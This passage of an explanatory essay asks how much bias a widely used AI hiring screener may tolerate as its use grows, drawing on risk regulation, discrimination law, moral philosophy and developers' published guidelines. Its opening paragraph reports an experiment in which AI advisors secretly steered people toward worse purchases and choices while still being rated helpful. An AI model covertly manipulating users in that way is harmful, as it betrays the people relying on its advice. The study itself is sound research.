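Resistance also seems weaker when people have no firm view. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about purchases and personal problems. Advisors that secretly aimed to promote a worse option shifted preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. More than three-quarters of people still called them helpful. These advisors were far more biased than a model with a slight slant, but the results suggest that AI's effect on political opinions may be a poor guide to how easily it can influence everyday choices.

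The screening model affects decisions directly, without having to persuade anyone. Each decision changed by the bias is a lost interview, so the total grows in proportion to use, reaching 25,000 a year. Small differences can also add up for one applicant over many applications. At the more selective employers in the earlier example, the model passes 2.0% of the first group and 1.5% of the second. After 50 independent applications, 36% of the first group would have no interviews, compared with 47% of the second. If the same model judged every application, its decisions would be less independent and the gap would probably be smaller.

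A recruiter who reviews the model's decisions could reduce the effect of its bias. In the face-judging experiment, people changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. If recruiters judged every application first and switched to the model's answer equally often when it disagreed, its bias would cause about 8,200 extra rejections instead of 25,000. But companies use screening models so that recruiters don't have to read every application, and a recruiter who sees only the applications that passed cannot reverse any of the rejections.

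## How safety regulators limit small risks to many people

Regulators of rockets, aircraft and chemical plants have long had to decide whether a risk that is tiny for each person is acceptable when many people bear it. They measure both individual risk, which is the probability of harm to one exposed person, and societal risk, which covers everyone exposed. They express societal risk either as the expected number of casualties or as the chance of an accident that kills many people at once.

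### Rocket launches and satellites

US rules for commercial space launches limit both the risk to each person and the total risk to the public. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, a launch may not give any member of the public more than a 1 in 1 million chance of being killed or seriously injured. The expected number of such casualties among the whole public must also be at most 0.0001.

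Suppose a rocket's path crosses a town of 1,000 people, and each has a 1 in 2 million chance of becoming a casualty. That is half the individual limit. The expected number of casualties is:

1,000 people × 0.0000005 = 0.0005

This is five times the collective limit, so the operator may not launch. If 200 people lived there, the same launch would be legal. With a million people exposed, their average risk could be at most 1 in 10 billion.

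Since 2016, the FAA, the US aviation and launch regulator, has required operators to combine the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast into one casualty figure. An operator therefore can't pass by keeping each risk just below the limit. An AI company that checked ten biases against a tolerance one at a time could miss that their combined harm exceeds it.

The limits apply to each launch and each reentry, and these criteria set no yearly total. IAASS, an international association for space safety, recommended the same 0.0001 limit per mission in 2014. It derived the limit from an annual target, a third of the risk that conventional aviation poses to people on the ground, using conditions at the time. Such a limit meets the annual target only while the number of flights stays about the same. Ten launches a year at the limit would total 0.001 expected casualties, and 200 would total 0.02.

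Satellite constellations take this further. US debris guidelines apply the same 1 in 10,000 figure to each satellite that falls back to Earth. If a company runs 10,000 satellites and replaces each one after five years, 2,000 fall every year:

2,000 satellites × 0.0001 = 0.2 casualties a year

Even if every satellite met the limit, the constellation could kill or injure someone about once every five years. The average risk to each of the world's 8 billion people would be 1 in 40 billion a year. US aviation officials estimated in a 2023 report to Congress that debris from large constellations could cause 0.6 casualties a year by 2035. SpaceX disputed this, saying its satellites burn up completely.

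### Faults in a whole fleet of aircraft

When regulators find a fault in aircraft already in service, they can estimate the risk for the whole fleet until someone repairs it. In simplified form:

expected deaths = flight hours before the repair × chance of a crash per hour × deaths per crash

Suppose a fault causes one crash in every 10 million flight hours. A passenger on a five-hour flight faces a risk of 1 in 2 million, which many people would accept. But a fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would average 1.5 crashes a year.

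After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018, US officials estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct the fault. Although this was a good reason to ground the fleet, they let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second one crashed in March 2019.

The fleet calculation suits AI because it includes the time a repair takes. If correcting the screening model's bias took three months, about 6,250 more applicants would lose an interview in the meantime.

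### Britain's tolerability framework

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses numerical guidelines to identify very high and very low risks, and weighs costs against benefits in between. It set out this framework in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE generally considers a risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear it for society's benefit. It considers a risk below 1 in 1 million a year broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable for the sake of its benefits only if whoever creates it keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE does not treat the figures as rigid benchmarks.

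ALARP means that a company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's since-withdrawn guide to major chemical hazards, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, mentioned a suggestion that the cost could reach ten times the benefit before a company might refuse. This ratio of cost to benefit was meant to rise as the risk approached the unacceptable level.

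Under this test, the number of people matters even without a separate limit on societal risk. A precaution that lowers each person's annual risk of death by 1 in 1 million would prevent 0.001 deaths a year among 1,000 people, a benefit worth £1,000 at the value of £1 million per death that HSE used in 2001. Among 10 million people, it would prevent ten deaths a year, a benefit worth £10 million. A company would have to spend far more in the second case, although each person's risk is the same.

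HSE also recognizes that low individual risks can add up to an unacceptable total. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which is within the broadly acceptable range. In a population of about 57 million, that meant roughly 38 deaths a year. HSE kept enforcing gas safety firmly, partly because the average hid a higher risk to tenants whose landlords skipped simple checks. An average bias can also hide larger biases in a few cases. For example, a half-point average gap may come entirely from a tenth of the vacancies.

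HSE's only general numerical limit on societal risk applies to single disasters. HSE regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit doesn't cover 50 separate accidents that kill one person each. The figure came from a study of the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

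HSE still relies on the framework and says its principles have not changed. But the part on societal risk has had less force than the part on individual risk. According to the withdrawn guide, HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk but to ask companies to make affordable improvements voluntarily.

### The Dutch benchmark for large accidents

The Netherlands also treats the two kinds of risk separately. Officials calculate individual risk for a place rather than an actual person. One local authority defines it in the official municipal gazette (Gemeenteblad, 2026) as the yearly chance that someone who stayed in that place constantly and unprotected would die in an accident with a hazardous substance. For homes near a gas pipeline, for example, the limit is 1 in 1 million.

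Group risk is the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least ten people. A decree in the Staatsblad (2013), the national law gazette, defines it per kilometer of transport route. The benchmark for accidents that kill *N* or more people is:

maximum frequency = 0.01 / *N*² per kilometer per year

Under one rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people is acceptable only if it is a hundredth as frequent. When it extended HSE's limit to accidents of other sizes, the withdrawn British guide assumed a less strict rule that allows ten times as many deaths at a tenth of the frequency.

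| Deaths in one accident | Dutch benchmark, per kilometer of route | British limit as extended, per site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |

Limits for a kilometer of railway and for a chemical site are not comparable, so the table shows only how fast each limit tightens. The Dutch rule gives extra weight to large disasters. The British guide noted that researchers had questioned such weighting, and favored comparing expected deaths.

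Suppose an accident on one kilometer of railway has a 1 in 2 million chance of happening each year and would kill all 500 residents of an apartment building. Each resident's risk is half the individual limit. But the benchmark for 500 deaths is 0.01 / 500², or 1 in 25 million a year, so the group risk is more than 12 times the benchmark. If the 500 people lived in scattered houses and each accident could kill only one of them, individual risk and expected deaths could stay the same, but the group risk would be zero.

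A benchmark of this kind could work for an AI failure that might cause a catastrophe in a single event, but it is no use for the screening model, whose 25,000 rejections happen one at a time.

The Dutch benchmark is not a hard legal limit, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de omgevingswet*, a guide from NIPV, the country's public safety institute. Municipalities have some freedom in how they deal with group risk. The province of South Holland still uses the benchmark under the planning law that took effect in 2024. According to its *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024), planners must weigh extra considerations before they approve a development that exceeds the benchmark. According to a report for the Ministerie van VROM, the former environment ministry, advisers complained that officials find group risk hard to work with, partly because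 it isn't a single number.

### What US regulators did about cancer risks

Written limits don't always show what regulators accept in practice. Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, reviewed 132 US federal decisions on substances that might cause cancer. For each decision, they collected any estimates regulators then had of the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed and the number of extra cancers in the whole population.

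Agencies always acted when the individual risk was above one threshold and never acted when it was below a second, lower threshold. Both thresholds fell as the expected number of cancers rose.

| Lifetime risk to the most exposed person | Few cancers expected in the population | Effects across the whole US population |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |

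Between these levels, agencies usually regulated when doing so would cost less than about $2 million per life saved. The Environmental Protection Agency explained most clearly how it used the total number of expected cancers when it declined to regulate radioactive emissions from certain phosphorus plants. It said that the risk to the most exposed people might have justified action by itself, but that very few cancers would result overall.

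Travis and colleagues found no strong correlation between the number of people exposed and the likelihood of regulation, although their study is often read as showing that regulators accept less risk when more people are exposed. That pattern appeared when they compared individual risk with the expected number of cancers, which depends on both population size and the risk to each person. Most of the decisions also came from one administration, and the estimates were deliberately high. For the sweetener saccharin, the Food and Drug Administration estimated 1,200 deaths a year but said the true number could be anywhere from zero to 1,200.

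Regulators accepted lower individual risks in larger populations, but the accepted risk fell much less than the population grew, so the expected number of cancers still rose. The populations in the study ranged from 9,700 people to 230 million, a 24,000-fold difference. If everyone faced the highest risk that agencies always left unregulated for a population of that size, the expected number of extra cancers over a lifetime would be about one in the smallest population and about 230 in the largest.

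### Why radiation experts warn against adding up tiny doses

Radiation specialists have a measure that could do the same job, but they advise against using it to predict deaths from very small doses. Collective dose is the average dose multiplied by the number of people who receive it. Suppose each of 8 billion people received one extra microsievert, about 1/2,400 of a typical year's natural background radiation. At the customary estimate of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, the prediction would be:

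8,000,000,000 people × 0.000001 sieverts × 0.05 = 400 deaths

The International Commission on Radiological Protection advised against such calculations in its 2007 recommendations, mainly because they are uncertain. The 5% figure comes largely from people who received much higher doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombs, and depends on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose down to zero. Direct evidence is weak below about 100 millisieverts, which is 100,000 times the dose in this example. If very small doses are less harmful than the assumption implies, most of the 400 deaths would never happen. A single total can also combine people living now with people exposed centuries later.

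None of this shows that tiny doses are harmless. The commission assumes that risk is proportional to dose when it sets limits, and it recommends using collective dose to compare ways to protect workers.

The warning applies directly to some estimates of AI harm, such as one that extrapolates from the effect of a strongly slanted chatbot to that of a slightly slanted one, then multiplies by 100 million readers. It applies much less to the screening model, because testers can measure the half-point gap at its actual size and every extra rejection is a decision the model really made.

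### Large gaps and real gaps in US discrimination law

Employment law deals with a harm much closer to the screening model's. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

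Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 include the four-fifths rule. Agencies generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. For the screening model, the ratio is:

49.5% / 50.0% = 0.99

The model passes the test easily. At the more selective employers, where it advances 2.0% of the first group and 1.5% of the second, the ratio is 0.75 and the model fails, although the second group loses 25,000 interviews in both cases.

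In a significance test, however, the screening model's gap over a full year of applications is about 16 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a realistic explanation.

A US appeals court had to choose between these approaches in a case about drug testing in the Boston police. From 1999 to 2006, about 1.3% of hair tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of tests on White officers and cadets. The plaintiffs denied using cocaine and argued that the test produced false positives with hair types common among Black people. Chance was an implausible explanation because the difference was more than seven standard deviations from what equal rates would produce. But 98.7% of Black employees and 99.7% of White employees passed, so the ratio of their pass rates was 0.99, the same as the screening model's. The lower court ruled for the police department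 because the gap was too small to be "practically significant".

The appeals court reversed that part of the decision. Kayatta (2014) wrote for the court in *Jones v. City of Boston* that plaintiffs don't have to prove practical significance to establish an initial case. He found no accepted definition of practical significance and showed that the four-fifths rule can give absurd results. If a department fired 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 White ones, 82% of the Black officers would keep their jobs, so the policy would pass the four-fifths test.

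Kayatta acknowledged two good opposing arguments, that a tiny gap is unlikely to conceal intentional discrimination and that it is hard to show a replacement practice would shrink a small gap. He answered that the later stages of a case already protect employers from trivial claims. This case continued for years. In 2016 the appeals court found the hair test job-related but left a jury to decide whether the department should have adopted an alternative with less impact, as the law firm NT Lakis' *Hair testing ruling by First Circuit illustrates challenge of defending selection practice* explains.

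Other courts have given more weight to the size of a gap. Maatman and Riley (2014), two lawyers who write about workplace class actions, singled out the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court. In the law review article *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, Stenger (2015) argued for requiring practical significance.

Kayatta was right that the four-fifths rule measures harm poorly, but statistical significance doesn't measure harm either. A large enough sample makes even a tiny gap significant, so a rule based only on significance is strictest where there is the most data. For a widely used AI model, that happens to be where the most people are affected, but the test still wouldn't show how many lost interviews are too many.

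#### The retreat from disparate-impact enforcement

The US government is now withdrawing from this area of law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9. In its view, the law covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap. In July 2026, the Education Department dropped its rule against unintentional discrimination in schools, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule, a key tool used to assess* (2026).

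The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the final rule was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep using the guidelines. The plan had reached White House review by the time Law360 published *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

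Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991, so private plaintiffs can still sue after guidelines are rescinded, and courts need not accept the Justice Department's reading of the statute. If courts did accept it, an employer using the screening model would probably win most cases over an unintended half-point gap. A matched-pair test could help plaintiffs prove causation.

### Numerical limits for AI

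Safety regulators can set limits on deaths because deaths can be counted and everyone agrees that each one is a serious loss. Even then, HSE points out that no agreed weights exist for comparing a child's death with an elderly person's, or a death from cancer with one from another cause. Most AI biases have no agreed unit of harm. A lost interview may keep one applicant out of a career and barely affect another. Nobody has an accepted way to compare 25,000 lost interviews with 100,000 slightly changed opinions.

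If employers interview a fixed number of people, each interview that one group loses to bias goes to someone in another group. A sum over all applicants would show no harm, even though the process would be unfair, so a company would have to count each group's losses separately.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes limits on AI risk that resemble those in other industries. A company might decide, for example, that its model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood of a cyberattack that causes a set amount of damage. The paper does not propose a value for either number. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, it recommends using such limits mainly to help set thresholds for a model's capabilities, and basing most decisions on those capability thresholds.

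Existing AI laws tend to contain only part of a numerical limit. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident. That is close to the size of accident in HSE's limit, but the law sets no maximum frequency. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the ratio of selection rates between groups, but sets no minimum ratio. The screening model's ratio would be 0.99 whether the bias had denied an interview to one applicant or to 25,000.

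## Whether tolerance should shrink as use grows

With a half-point gap in the screening model, the second group gets 250 fewer interviews a year if 50,000 of its members apply, and 2.5 million fewer if 500 million do. A company could accept the same gap at both volumes, or lower its tolerance as use grows. The choice depends partly on moral views about adding up small harms, and partly on what it costs to reduce the bias.

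### The case for a constant rate

A model's benefits grow with use, just as its harm does. Let *b* be the benefit of screening one application, *ε* the size of the bias, and *h* the harm of one wrong decision. The net benefit of *N* applications is:

*N* × (*b* − *hε*)

Doubling *N* doubles the result but can't turn a gain into a loss, so a model worth using for 1,000 applicants is also worth using for a billion. Each applicant in the second group has a 49.5% chance of an interview at either scale, so having more applicants doesn't strengthen anyone's complaint.

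The effect of a limit on total harm also depends on what counts as one service. If 100 companies each screened 50,000 second-group applicants with identical copies of the model, each company would cause 250 extra rejections. If they merged, the new company would cause 25,000, although the merger changed nothing for any applicant. A limit between those two totals would forbid the merged service and allow the 100 separate ones.

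These are good arguments that growth alone doesn't make a useful model harmful, but they don't show that the company should leave the bias uncorrected. A $1 million correction costs $20 per second-group applicant when 50,000 apply, and 20 cents when 5 million do.

### The case for capping the total

Some harms depend on a model's total effect across users because they affect something that people share, such as an election result. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the 2000 US presidential election, by 537 votes. If a slanted model had switched the votes of one in every 1,000 of its users from Bush to Al Gore, 50,000 users in Florida would have been too few to change the result, since the margin would have shrunk by only 100 votes, but 500,000 users would have cut it by 1,000 and made Gore president. To prevent the bias from changing the result, the tolerance would have to fall in proportion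 to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of users.

The same is true of a failure so serious that one occurrence would be catastrophic. If a developer will accept at most a 1% chance of such a failure over a model's lifetime, the acceptable risk per use is 1 in 100 million for a million uses and 1 in 100 billion for a billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this point about nuclear reactors in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An engineer might ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component will fail disastrously, but with many reactors, each containing many such components, that risk would soon be run a million times.

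A cap on the total is harder to justify for lost interviews, because the 25,001st does no more damage than the first. It can also allow severe bias at low volumes. Under a cap of 25,000 extra rejections, a service with 50,000 second-group applicants could reject all of them, since half would have been rejected anyway. US launch regulators avoid this problem by limiting each person's risk as well as the total.

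### Whether trivial harms add up

Some philosophers deny that enough trivial harms must add up to a serious one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where he is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon held that the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what he is suffering.

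Alex Voorhoeve developed a more precise version in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). The strength of each person's claim depends on how much that person stands to gain or lose. The decision-maker adds up only the claims that are strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side. Enough people facing the loss of a limb could therefore outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches could. Philosophers call this limited aggregation.

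On this view, a slight slant in answers about a tax proposal could never outweigh a serious harm to one person, even if 100 million people read those answers. But the test is relative, so if removing the slant only raised the price slightly for each customer, the claims on both sides would be small and all of them would count. The developer couldn't then dismiss the slant as trivial.

Limited aggregation has its own problems. Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that societies already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience, for example by allowing speeds at which more people die on the roads. If that is acceptable, small benefits to many people can outweigh a few deaths. A defender of limited aggregation can reply that drivers accept a small risk in return for a benefit to themselves, which is different from choosing to let a particular person die.

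#### Effects too small to notice

Parfit's best-known argument against ignoring tiny harms involves a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In one version, each torturer causes one victim severe pain by pressing a button a thousand times, though no single press makes a noticeable difference. In another, each torturer presses the button once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that the torturers still act wrongly, because of what they do together.

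The torturers example works best as an argument about effects that accumulate on the same person. Every victim ends up in severe pain, so even someone who accepts only limited aggregation can condemn the torturers. A hundred million readers who each shift their opinion slightly are different because no single reader is affected much, unless the shifts combine into something larger, such as an election result. A closer parallel is an applicant screened by the same model at many employers, since 50 decisions can greatly affect that person's prospects even if each one makes little difference.

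#### A small chance or a whole interview

People could describe the screening model's harm as a half-point drop in the chance of an interview for each of 5 million applicants, or as 25,000 lost interviews. The choice matters for limited aggregation, because a half-point drop looks trivial but a lost interview may not. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defended judging a policy by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve defended the opposite approach in *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013). They argued that if a decision-maker knows full information would favor one option, not knowing who will lose is no reason to choose the other.

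Counting 25,000 lost interviews seems more accurate here, because the company can be almost sure that they will happen. Even if we judge the bias by its effect on each applicant's prospects, everyone in the second group has grounds for complaint, since it lowers their chances and gives them nothing in return.

### Balancing harm against the cost of reducing it

Public health has long weighed small effects on many people. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose showed in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. Mothers under 30 were individually the least likely to have a child with Down's syndrome, but they had so many of the births that they accounted for half the cases, compared with 13% for mothers aged 40 and over.

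Rose concluded from such examples that a measure which greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it, which he called the prevention paradox. Correcting the half-point gap would do almost nothing for the average applicant, but it would prevent the loss of 25,000 interviews a year. Correcting a 5-point gap that affected 50,000 applicants would prevent the loss of only 2,500.

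Rose also warned that a small risk from a measure can easily outweigh its small benefit to each person. In a large trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol, the treatment seemed to kill more people than it saved, although fatal complications occurred in only about one patient in 1,000 a year. Correcting the screening model carries a similar risk. If the correction lowered another group's pass rate by half a point, it could do as much harm as it prevented, and the new harm would be just as hard to detect.

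#### A simple cost model

Suppose that reducing a bias to *ε* costs *c*/*ε*, paid once. Halving the remaining bias then doubles the total spent so far. If *N* people are exposed and each wrong decision does harm *h*, the sum to minimize is:

total cost = *c*/*ε* + *hNε*

Allowing a slightly larger bias reduces the first term at a rate of *c*/*ε*² and increases the second at a rate of *hN*. The total is lowest where the two rates are equal:

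*c*/*ε*² = *hN*, so *ε* = √(*c* / *hN*)

A hundredfold rise in use therefore lowers the best tolerance to a tenth of its previous value. Total harm at that tolerance still grows, but only tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

For the screening model, suppose each lost interview does $100 of harm and reducing the gap to half a point costs $2.5 million (both figures are invented). Then *c* is $12,500. With 5 million second-group applicants over the period the correction lasts, the best tolerance is half a point, and the remaining bias causes 25,000 lost interviews, which do $2.5 million of harm. With 500 million applicants, the best tolerance is 0.05 points. The company would spend $25 million on the correction, and the remaining bias would cause 250,000 lost interviews.

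The table compares this rule with a constant rate and a fixed cap. All three allow a half-point gap at 5 million applicants.

| Rule | 50,000 second-group applicants | 5 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.5 points; 250 rejections | 0.5 points; 25,000 | 0.5 points; 2.5 million |
| Balancing a one-time cost | 5 points; 2,500 rejections | 0.5 points; 25,000 | 0.05 points; 250,000 |
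| Fixed cap on the total | 50 points; 25,000 rejections | 0.5 points; 25,000 | 0.005 points; 25,000 |

The cost model allows a 5-point gap at the smallest service, which few people would consider fair. Balancing total costs does not protect individuals, so a company using this rule would also need an upper limit on the rate.

#### When the number of uses cancels out

Some corrections cost money every time someone uses the model. The company might pay recruiters to check borderline applications, or run the model several times on each one. If reducing the bias to *ε* costs *k*/*ε* per applicant, the total is:

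*N* × (*k*/*ε* + *hε*)

*N* multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect the best tolerance, which is √(*k*/*h*). If reaching half a point cost 50 cents per applicant and a lost interview again did $100 of harm, half a point would be the best tolerance at every volume, as the constant-rate rule says. If a correction has both kinds of cost, the best tolerance falls as use grows and then levels off at √(*k*/*h*).

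How far tolerance should shrink also depends on how fast the one-time cost of reducing the bias rises as the bias gets smaller. If each halving of the bias cost the same amount, the best tolerance would be proportional to 1/*N*, which amounts to a fixed cap on total harm. If the cost grew with 1/*ε*², as it might when testing is the main expense, a hundredfold rise in use would lower the best tolerance only by a factor of about 4.6. Much of the disagreement over whether to use a constant rate or a fixed cap could therefore be about engineering costs instead of ethics.

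This simple model assumes that harm is proportional to both the bias and the number of people exposed, which is reasonable for lost interviews but may be wrong for persuasion. It also assumes that the company can estimate *c* and *h* and reduce the bias as far as it likes. In practice, corrections may stop working before the bias falls to 0.05 points.

*N* should count every second-group applicant screened while a correction remains useful. If the company replaces the screening model after three months and has to start again, only 1.25 million second-group applicants benefit, and the best tolerance doubles to 1 point. If the correction carries over to later models, the applicants screened by those models count too. A company that expects its service to grow should revisit the tolerance, because each fourfold rise in use halves the best value.

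### Checking whether a model meets the limit

The sample needed to detect a bias grows in proportion to 1/*ε*², so a strict tolerance may be impossible to check. To show that any gap is within half a point, the company needs about 210,000 applications from each group, even if the model is unbiased. Here are the equivalent figures for a service with 500 million applicants a year in each group:

| Rule | Tolerance (points) | Applications needed per group | Share of the year's applications |
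|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.5 | 210,000 | 0.04% |
| Balancing a one-time cost | 0.05 | 21 million | 4.2% |
| Fixed cap on the total | 0.005 | 2.1 billion | 420% |

If the tolerance is a constant rate, the same sample size is enough at any volume. If it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of use, the sample grows in proportion to use, so the company must always test the same share of its applications. If the tolerance is a fixed cap on total extra rejections, the sample grows with the square of use. A cap of 25,000 becomes impossible to verify from ordinary results at about 119 million applicants per group, because the test would then need every application the service receives.

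Matched pairs would help. If 5% of pairs were discordant, the company could check the 0.005-point limit with about 210 million pairs, though it would learn only the effect of whatever detail it changed. Beyond that, it would have to rely on how it built the system. For instance, removing names from applications before they reach the model rules out any direct effect of the name, however small, but not a bias against a writing style.

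A fixed cap may still be the right goal if the harm is a catastrophe, even though no test can confirm that a model meets it. But a company that announces such a cap and then reports no failures in a few thousand test cases has given almost no evidence that its model meets the cap.

### The comparison, the losers and the chance of repair

Whether a half-point gap is an improvement depends on what the model replaces. When economists sent fictitious applications to large American companies, distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. If human recruiters showed the same bias toward the 5 million applicants, they would cause 105,000 extra rejections, and using the model instead would prevent 80,000 of those. However, recruiters' biases partly offset one another, while employers who use the same model all share its bias.

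Comparing a new model with the previous one is easier, but small increases in bias can add up over several versions. Comparing it with having no model shows whether the service is worth running. None of these comparisons shows whether the company should reduce the bias further, since a model can be better than human recruiters and still have a gap the company could easily remove.

The cost model also ignores who gains and who loses. Employers save money, and some applicants in the first group may get interviews they would otherwise have missed, but the second group bears all the losses. If the company counts the savings against the lost interviews, it treats benefits to others as making up for the second group's losses. It could instead give those losses a higher value of *h*. Quadrupling *h* would halve the best tolerance.

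The limit can be looser if the company can repair the harm. If it could later undo three-quarters of the damage at little cost, *h* would fall to a quarter and the best tolerance would double. Repair is difficult in the screening example because nobody can identify the 25,000 people the bias affected. The company would have to rescreen about 2.5 million rejected applications with a corrected model, and many of the jobs would already be filled. A changed election result is even harder to reverse.

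### What developers have published about scale

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document that describes how it wants them to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should generally answer. For some tasks, it should refuse even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others.

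This reasoning weighs rates of benefit and harm, so it leads to the same decision at any volume. Suppose 999 of 1,000 users each gain one unit of benefit from an answer, and the other does 10,000 units of harm. Claude should refuse, and it should still refuse if a million people ask, because the benefit and the harm are both a thousand times larger. Askell and colleagues also point out that unhelpful answers have downsides and are never automatically safe. Those downsides also grow with use.

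Elsewhere they do give weight to the total. They list the number of people affected among the things that make a harm worse, along with its severity and whether it is reversible. They warn that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views "could have an outsized effect on society". They add that copies of the same model have identical weights (the numbers learned in training), so the copies' choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. They generally hold Claude to a higher standard for things it does without being asked, which would include a hiring bias that no employer requested.

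None of this gives Anthropic a numerical tolerance. The advice also concerns choices that Claude can consider while writing a response, but the screening model's bias is not visible in any single response.

In a version of its Model Spec that has since been replaced, OpenAI (2025) compared the risks of AI to those of any system that "interacts with hundreds of millions of users", and promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", among other things. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the current version, dated October 29, 2026, around five values, including minimizing harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an earlier one and reported that the promises about exclusion and manipulation are unchanged.

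Those promises are about how people use the models. They would clearly cover an employer who deliberately excluded a group at scale, but it is less clear that they would cover an accidental half-point gap. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. If models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, it argues, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That leaves the company, rather than the model, to decide how much total harm is acceptable.

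### Legal duties that depend on reach

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Once the European Commission has designated such a service, its provider must assess risks to fundamental rights, elections and other matters at least once a year, take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce them, and pay for an annual independent audit. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025.

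The threshold determines which services must look for problems, but it doesn't set a tolerance for the problems they find. A service that grew from 450,000 users to 44 million would stay below the threshold, although the cost model above would lower its tolerance almost tenfold. A service with 400 million users has the same list of duties as one with 45 million. Lawmakers allowed some adjustment, because what counts as a proportionate response can depend on how many people a risk affects.

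The EU's AI Act also takes a model's reach into account. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model normally falls into this category because of the amount of computation used to train it, but the Commission can also designate a model after considering other criteria. These include the number of registered end users and whether the model has "a high impact on the internal market due to its reach", which the Act presumes when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

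The Act's duties for hiring systems do not depend on how much a system is used. A provider must reduce risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and the Act sets no numerical limit on bias between groups.
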